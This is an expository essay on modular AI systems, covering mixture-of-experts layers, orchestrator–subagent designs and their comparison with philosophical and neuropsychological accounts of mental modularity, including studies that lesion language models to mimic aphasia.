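A developer who can afford strong models for only some agents should probably use them as subagents. Kim and colleagues paired strong and weak models from the same company on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored 2 to 5 points higher than the reverse. Both arrangements did worse than using the strong model for every agent. These orchestrators had no special training, unlike the small one that Liu and colleagues trained to direct stronger executors.

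Decentralised groups, in which agents work as peers, may do better than centralised ones when nobody can tell in advance where the answer lies, since an orchestrator then has little basis for dividing the search. The evidence for this is thin. The 9.2% relative gain on BrowseComp-Plus is only about three percentage points. Among the three newer models, decentralised groups beat centralised ones with Gemini 3.0 Pro (50% to 44%), tied with GPT-5.2 (both 48%) and lost with Gemini 3.0 Flash (40% to 48%).

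When agents work without any contact, there must be some way to pick out the right answer afterwards. If a program has to pass a reliable test, ten independent attempts are useful even if nine fail. Without a test, a vote can pick the answer, but only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

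## How far the comparison with human cognition holds

Much of the vocabulary for modular AI comes from descriptions of people and minds, including "experts" that specialise, "agents" that delegate and a "workspace" that broadcasts. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether the human mind consists of modules, and their arguments provide some fairly exact tests of the comparison with AI.

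### Fodor's nine features

Jerry Fodor listed nine features of mental modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he counted a system as modular if it had most of them to an appreciable degree. The most important feature is informational encapsulation. An encapsulated system can use only the input it is processing and the information it stores itself.

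The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system can't use the knowledge that they are equal.

The table applies the nine features to an expert in a mixture-of-experts layer, a subagent like those in Anthropic's 2025 research system, and a simple software tool (a calculator that an agent can call).

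| Feature | Expert | Subagent | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity (handles a narrow range of inputs) | Partly: it favours some tokens but usually processes a mix of topics | No: it can attempt any task, and its instruction narrows only the current one | Yes: it accepts only arithmetic |
| Mandatory operation (runs automatically on the right input) | Yes: it runs whenever its score is high enough | No: the orchestrator decides whether to start it | Partly: the agent decides whether to call it, but it then follows a fixed procedure |
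| Limited central access (other parts cannot see its intermediate steps) | Yes: later layers receive its output but not its neurons' activity | Mostly: the orchestrator usually sees a summary, though a developer could pass on the full log | Yes: it returns only the result |
| Speed (half a second or less) | Yes: it does a few matrix multiplications per token | No: it may take dozens of steps | Yes: simple sums take almost no time |
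| Informational encapsulation | No: its input already contains information from the rest of the context | Partly: it cannot see the orchestrator's context, but it has the model's general knowledge and can search for more | Yes: it uses only the numbers it receives and its own code |
| Shallow output (cheap to compute and not very specific) | Unclear: its output is cheap, but a vector's content has no agreed measure of specificity | No: it returns detailed conclusions after a long search | Partly: its output is cheap, but an exact number is very specific |
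| Fixed neural location | Yes, in a sense: it has its own weights | No: many subagents can run on the same weights | Yes, in a sense: it has its own code |
| Characteristic breakdown | Partly: removing it may impair some tasks more than others, but most tasks use many experts | No: losing it loses a piece of the current task, not a type of ability | Yes: without it, the agent gets worse at arithmetic but not at other things |
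| Characteristic development | No: nothing fixes in advance which role it acquires in training | No: the orchestrator creates it for one task | No: a programmer writes it |

Of the three, the calculator is the closest to a module in Fodor's sense, although it resembles a mind the least. A tool such as web search fits Fodor's description less well because it is slower and covers every subject.

### Why an expert is not encapsulated

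A useful test of whether an expert is encapsulated is whether results computed elsewhere in the system can affect its output. An expert computes its output from one vector and its own weights and cannot look anything up, but that is too weak a test because any mathematical function would pass it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that encapsulation becomes a trivial criterion if everything a system draws on counts as part of its input.

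An expert in a transformer can use information from elsewhere in the model, because its input comes from the residual stream. That input already reflects the output of earlier layers and whatever attention has brought in from the rest of the text.

Here is an invented example with vectors of two numbers. Let the word "bank" contribute $(1, 0)$. In a text about rivers, attention adds $(0, 1)$, and in a text about money it adds $(0, -1)$. A neuron inside an expert has the weights $(1, 2)$ and outputs zero if the total is negative:

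$$\text{rivers: } \max(0,\; 1 + 2) = 3, \qquad \text{money: } \max(0,\; 1 - 2) = 0.$$

The same neuron in the same expert is active in one text but not in the other. If it behaved like the visual system in the Müller-Lyer illusion, it would respond to "bank" in the same way regardless of the rest of the text. An expert could learn weights that ignore the context, but the architecture doesn't require this.

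Human perception may not be fully encapsulated either, as the philosopher Jesse Prinz has argued. In one experiment, listeners heard sentences with a cough in place of one sound. They heard "wheel" in "The *eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "The *eel is on the orange", so the meaning of the sentence seems to have affected what they heard. Hearsay-II recovered missing words from their neighbours in a similar way. Defenders of encapsulation attribute many such effects in humans to attention or judgement rather than perception, and the dispute continues. An expert's lack of encapsulation therefore shows that it is not a module in Fodor's sense, but not necessarily that it differs from the parts of a brain.

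### Is the whole mind modular?

Fodor thought that only input systems, such as those for vision and speech, were modular. He argued that the central systems, which settle what a person believes, could not be. Any belief may be relevant to any other, so a fact about plants could in principle bear on a question in astronomy. People also judge a belief by how well it fits with everything else they believe. Finding relevant beliefs and judging fit both require wide access to memory, which an encapsulated system does not have.

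Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers defend massive modularity, the view that the whole mind, including the parts that reason and plan, consists of modules. This view requires a weaker definition of "module". Carruthers allows modules to share parts and to use some information from outside, as long as they cannot use all of it.

One of his arguments, which resembles Simon's parable of the watchmakers, is that complex organisms evolve by small changes, and this is easier if one part can change without disturbing the rest. Critics reply that many biological traits can't change separately. For example, the number of lungs depends on the same developmental mechanisms as the body's left-right symmetry, and it may be impossible to enlarge one area of the brain without affecting others.

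Carruthers also argues that a mind with unrestricted access to its own knowledge could not make a decision in a reasonable time. But having access to a store of knowledge does not require searching all of it. A program with an index can find one record among millions without reading the rest.

Prinz adds that evidence for particular high-level modules is weak. Some psychologists have proposed a separate module for reasoning about social exchange, but people with deficits in this area have other social impairments. People who do well at one kind of high-level task also tend to do well at others, which suggests a common mechanism. Defenders of massive modularity can reply that the modules share parts, though this makes the theory harder to test.

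The two sides may also mean different things by "module". Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022) think defenders mean a part with a specialised function, while opponents mean an encapsulated part. Egeland (2024) replies that most defenders also require a module to handle a particular domain, so the two sides still have something to disagree about.

A mixture-of-experts model is not massively modular on any of these definitions, because its attention steps and residual stream are used for every subject. The experts would pass Carruthers's weaker test of encapsulation, since each works from a single vector, which cannot hold everything in a long context, but almost any part of any system would pass it too. An agent with software tools is closer to Fodor's original picture, in which narrow, encapsulated systems such as vision supply information to a general system that can combine information on any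 subject. The match is loose, because vision runs automatically, while a tool runs only when the agent calls it.

### The input problem

Fodor's input problem is a further objection to massive modularity. If every part of the mind handles only one domain, something has to send each input to the right part. News of a broken promise, for example, should go to the module for social exchange. But whatever sorts the inputs has to handle every kind, so it cannot be specialised for one domain.

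The psychologist Clark Barrett argued in 2005 that the mind needs no central system to sort information and send it to specialised systems. In his model, perceptual systems put their results in a common workspace, and each specialised system responds only to results that fit it, much as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape. The knowledge sources in Hearsay-II worked somewhat like this. Each one responded to particular changes on the blackboard, the system's shared workspace, but a scheduler still chose which of them ran next.

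A learned router combines features of both proposals. It processes every token, whatever the subject, so it is as general as Fodor said the sorter must be. But each expert's row in the router's matrix acts as a template, like the shape of an enzyme: among vectors of the same length, the one that points in the same direction as the row scores highest. The layer then only has to pick the experts with the highest scores. This partly answers Fodor's objection by showing that a general sorter can be very simple.

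The router, however, depends on a vector that already contains the information needed for sorting. With "bank", attention determines whether the text is about rivers or money, and the router could separate the two cases only after that. The attention steps and earlier layers are general systems that draw on the whole context, so the learned router leaves most of the difficult part of the problem to them. Fixed routing in the first layers of DeepSeek-V4 avoids this dependence by using only the token's identity, but it can't distinguish the two meanings. Experts also don't correspond neatly to subjects, so a router's success does not show that it can solve the sorting problem Fodor had in mind.

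When a system delegates to subagents, the orchestrator alone handles the input problem of deciding which subagent receives which task. It can send a legal question to one subagent and a statistical question to another because it is a general language model that can process both.

Massive modularity raises a similar problem about outputs, since something has to combine results from different domains. Carruthers suggests that language does this in people by expressing thoughts from several domains in one sentence. AI agents also combine their results through text. The resemblance is close, but developers chose this arrangement, so it is no evidence that human thought works the same way.

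### The homunculus regress

If vision worked by the eyes sending a picture to a viewer inside the head, that viewer would also have to see, which would require another viewer inside it, and so on without end. Philosophers call the inner viewer a homunculus, or little man, and the series the homunculus regress.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in *Brainstorms* (1978) that homunculi are acceptable in an explanation if each is simpler than the whole it helps to explain. A theorist can keep dividing an ability into simpler ones until each is something a plain machine could do, such as comparing two numbers. Hearsay-II fits this pattern fairly well. None of its knowledge sources could process a spoken question alone, and one of them did little more than group sounds into syllables.

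This reply doesn't work for subagents that are copies of the same model as the orchestrator. If we explain how the system answers a research question by saying that the orchestrator interprets it and the subagents investigate, we give each part the same abilities we set out to explain. The delegation ends because each successive subagent receives a smaller task, but the subagents are no simpler than the orchestrator. Dividing the work can explain how a system covers more documents than fit in one context, or why it finishes sooner, but not how any one agent makes sense of a document.

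The reply may become available again inside the model, because a transformer consists of operations such as multiplying by a matrix, adding vectors and picking the highest score, none of which could answer a question by itself. But listing these operations does not yet explain the model's ability to answer questions. Researchers have traced some short steps, such as the appearance of "spider" in Claude's J-space, but nobody has traced a whole research task.

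Systems that mix different kinds of parts are an intermediate case. If an agent sends its arithmetic to a calculator, we can explain how the system adds by explaining a much simpler device. If it sends a question to a smaller language model, we make some progress, but much of the original ability remains to be explained.

### Parts that "know" and "decide"

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker reject even Dennett's limited use of homunculi. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that only a whole person or animal can see, believe or decide, because we apply these words based on what whole creatures do. In their view, saying that part of a brain decides something is meaningless rather than false. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

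Dennett later replied that scientists attribute only a reduced version of a person's abilities to the parts, and that doing so is useful when it leads to a simpler explanation. The disagreement matters for AI because engineers routinely describe the parts of their systems in psychological terms.

Many of these descriptions are harmless shorthand. For example, "The router chose expert 3" means that expert 3 had one of the highest scores. "The logic expert reasons" is more misleading, because the expert of that name in MiCRo learned largely from mathematical text and can't work through a problem without the rest of the model. Bennett and Hacker's objection is a good reason to describe what such a part does and what happens when someone removes it.

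Bennett and Hacker's objection to saying that a part of a creature understands something applies less neatly to subagents. A subagent is part of a larger system, but like the orchestrator it takes instructions, uses tools and gives answers. If it makes sense to say that the orchestrator understands a question, it makes equal sense to say so of the subagent. Bennett and Hacker would probably reject both statements because they tie such words to the behaviour of living creatures, rather than because the subagent is only a part.

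### What brain damage shows

Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations in patients with brain damage, much as AI researchers look for them by ablation.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case for language and knowledge of the world. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all ability to produce or understand language, but some can still play chess, do arithmetic and deal with complex social situations. People with semantic dementia can still speak, but struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures.

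Brain scans of healthy people support a separation between language and reasoning. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or work out what a computer program does. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, note that some researchers think this evidence relies too heavily on one scanning method, and that others question whether the two can be separated at all.

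### A double dissociation without separate modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, challenged the step from damage to modules. He trained an artificial network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, the network represented concrete words with more features of meaning than abstract ones. It also had two sets of connections:

- Feed-forward connections carried information from the spelling towards the meaning.
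- Recurrent connections fed the resulting pattern back into the network, which allowed it to correct a rough first result.

Concrete words had more features that the recurrent connections could use, so they depended less on the feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words.

The network had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, since both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but a neuropsychologist who saw only these results would probably infer such modules. The double dissociation did reflect a real division in the network, between two stages of processing. Random damage to either set of connections could also produce either deficit, so a single pair of patients would not reliably show which set was damaged in each.

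Selective reporting can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism and argues that its apparent dissociations are just the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose researchers damage such a network in 1,000 random ways, and the differences between its scores on two tasks are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 of the damaged networks will be at least 20 points worse on the first task than on the second, and about 23 will show the reverse. Anyone who reported only these cases would seem to have found two modules.

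The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for revealing cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence. Double dissociations are still useful evidence, and defenders of the method can say that they never needed proof. The same caution applies to ablation in AI, so it matters that Han and colleagues tested their chosen neurons on other tasks.

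### Looking for a language network in AI

Mahowald and colleagues suggested that language models might also need separate mechanisms for language and thought. They distinguished formal competence, which covers grammar and the correct use of words, from functional competence, which covers reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. Developers could build in the separation, for example by connecting a model to a calculator, or it could develop during training.

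The examples of poor functional competence, such as GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition, are now out of date. Models have become much better at reasoning without a built-in division of this kind, which counts against the idea that they need one, although training may have produced one.

Hanna and colleagues looked for a separation between formal and functional competence in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five main tasks tested formal competence, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and five tested functional competence, such as remembering which box contains an apple. For each task, they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough for the model to do the task.

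To test a circuit, they ran the model on one prompt but gave all connections outside the circuit the activity from a different prompt. They then calculated

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_{\varnothing}}{m - m_{\varnothing}},$$

where $m$ is the normal model's score, $m_{\varnothing}$ the score when all the activity comes from the other prompt, and $m_C$ the score when only the circuit keeps its original activity. If these are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.65, $F$ is 0.85, which was the minimum for a circuit to qualify. Running one task's circuit on another task gives a measure of how far the two rely on the same mechanism. The table shows the median results:

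| Pair of tasks | Jaccard similarity of their connections | $F$ when one circuit does the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The circuits for two formal tasks shared only slightly more connections than the circuits for a formal and a functional task. However, the formal circuits were better at doing each other's tasks, and clustering the tasks by these scores put all the formal ones in one group. The separation was clearer when the researchers repeated this analysis with neurons instead of connections.

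Even so, a circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about 11% of the performance on another. The human language network responds to grammar and word meaning in much the same way, but Hanna and colleagues found no mechanism that unified in the models they studied. Han and colleagues found a stronger separation by ablating neurons in larger models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results can both be right.

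### Artificial aphasia

Several groups have deliberately damaged language models to see whether the results resemble aphasia. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the most favourable evidence for mixture-of-experts models. They compared OLMoE with a dense model, OLMo, and studied Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and poor grammar but often understand fairly well, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

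They trained each model on transcripts of patients' speech and ranked its experts, or groups of neurons, by how much they contributed to learning each type of aphasia. Disabling the top 2% (about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts) lowered the score on a text version of a clinical test more than disabling the same number at random. In OLMoE, disabling the experts linked to Wernicke's aphasia lowered the score faster than disabling those linked to Broca's. In the dense model, the two had similar effects.

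This suggests that the relevant functions are easier to locate in OLMoE, but the overall score measures severity and doesn't identify a syndrome. The random experts matched the targeted ones in number but may not have run as often. Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that routing itself may partly explain why damage to experts has such local effects.

In a more demanding test, reported in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) took five models with about 1 billion parameters each and set between 25% and 100% of the weights to zero in one part of one layer at a time. Another language model then checked for symptoms of aphasia in the outputs and in 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech mostly from people with aphasia.

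| Symptom | AphasiaBank | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repeating in loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The set-up accounts for some of these differences. The model figures include intact and lightly damaged models, and always choosing the most likely next token encourages loops. How symptoms combine is therefore better evidence. In a smaller sample labelled by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, compared with none of 255 from language models. Roll and colleagues conclude that the familiar types of aphasia depend on how the human brain is organised and would not arise in just any damaged language system.

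*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found much closer matches by searching for them. Its program disabled attention heads until a classifier trained largely on patients' speech classified the output as aphasic. The program succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, and human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers. This is compatible with the results of Roll and colleagues, because some damage produces speech like a patient's although typical damage does not. Unlike the program, a stroke does not select brain tissue to match a diagnosis. The sets of heads for different types of aphasia also overlapped considerably.

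A comparison can build in the resemblance it is meant to test. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) used programs trained on data from stroke patients to predict which brain damage would match a language model's errors. The predictions differed for errors of meaning and errors of sound, in line with a known division in the brain. The paper acknowledges that this division may come from the patients' data rather than the language model's organisation.

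*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes using the differences instead. Researchers would start from a component a model is known to lack, predict which of the model's errors should and shouldn't match those of patients, and test those predictions. For example, comparing models trained on text with models trained on speech might help show whether people have separate routes for reading by spelling and by sound. This seems a better use of the analogy because it doesn't assume the model is organised like a brain.

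### Which comparisons are justified

The comparison is most convincing for function. In both brains and AI systems, learning one skill can interfere with another, and specialised parts need each other's results but can't exchange everything. The best argument for the analogy is that similar solutions have appeared in language models without anyone copying them from the brain. Nobody trained the models that Han and colleagues studied to use different neurons for language and arithmetic, and nobody designed Claude's J-space. Defenders can add that two systems may do the same job by different means, and that researchers can remove any part of a language model and then put it back, an experiment no one could do on a person.

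In both brains and language models, damage to a small part can impair one ability much more than others. This is evidence that some functions are partly separable in both, but not that brains and models have the same separate parts or that those parts work in the same way.

The case for similar mechanisms is much weaker. Load balancing moves tokens between experts just to even out the work, which has more to do with computational efficiency than with any theory of thought. Even the J-space, the closest match to a mechanism from neuroscience, lacks the brain's recurrent loops and dedicated cells.

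Development differs too. Children in all cultures learn to talk on roughly the same schedule, with single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24. An expert has no such schedule, and its role depends partly on random starting weights. The separation of language and thought in the adult brain may also be a poor guide to training a model. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults do not show that the two develop separately. Mahowald and colleagues themselves note that children with delayed access to language are also delayed in social reasoning.

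Treating a group of agents as one mind is the hardest part of the comparison to justify. The parts of a person's mind belong to one body and one continuing life. An orchestrator's subagents have separate contexts, can reach contradictory conclusions, and may run on different models. A developer can also start a hundred of them or stop them all. In the example of Alder and Birch, one agent had the footnote about the motorway and another had the question that made it important. A person who knew both might still have missed the connection, but neither agent had the information to make it.
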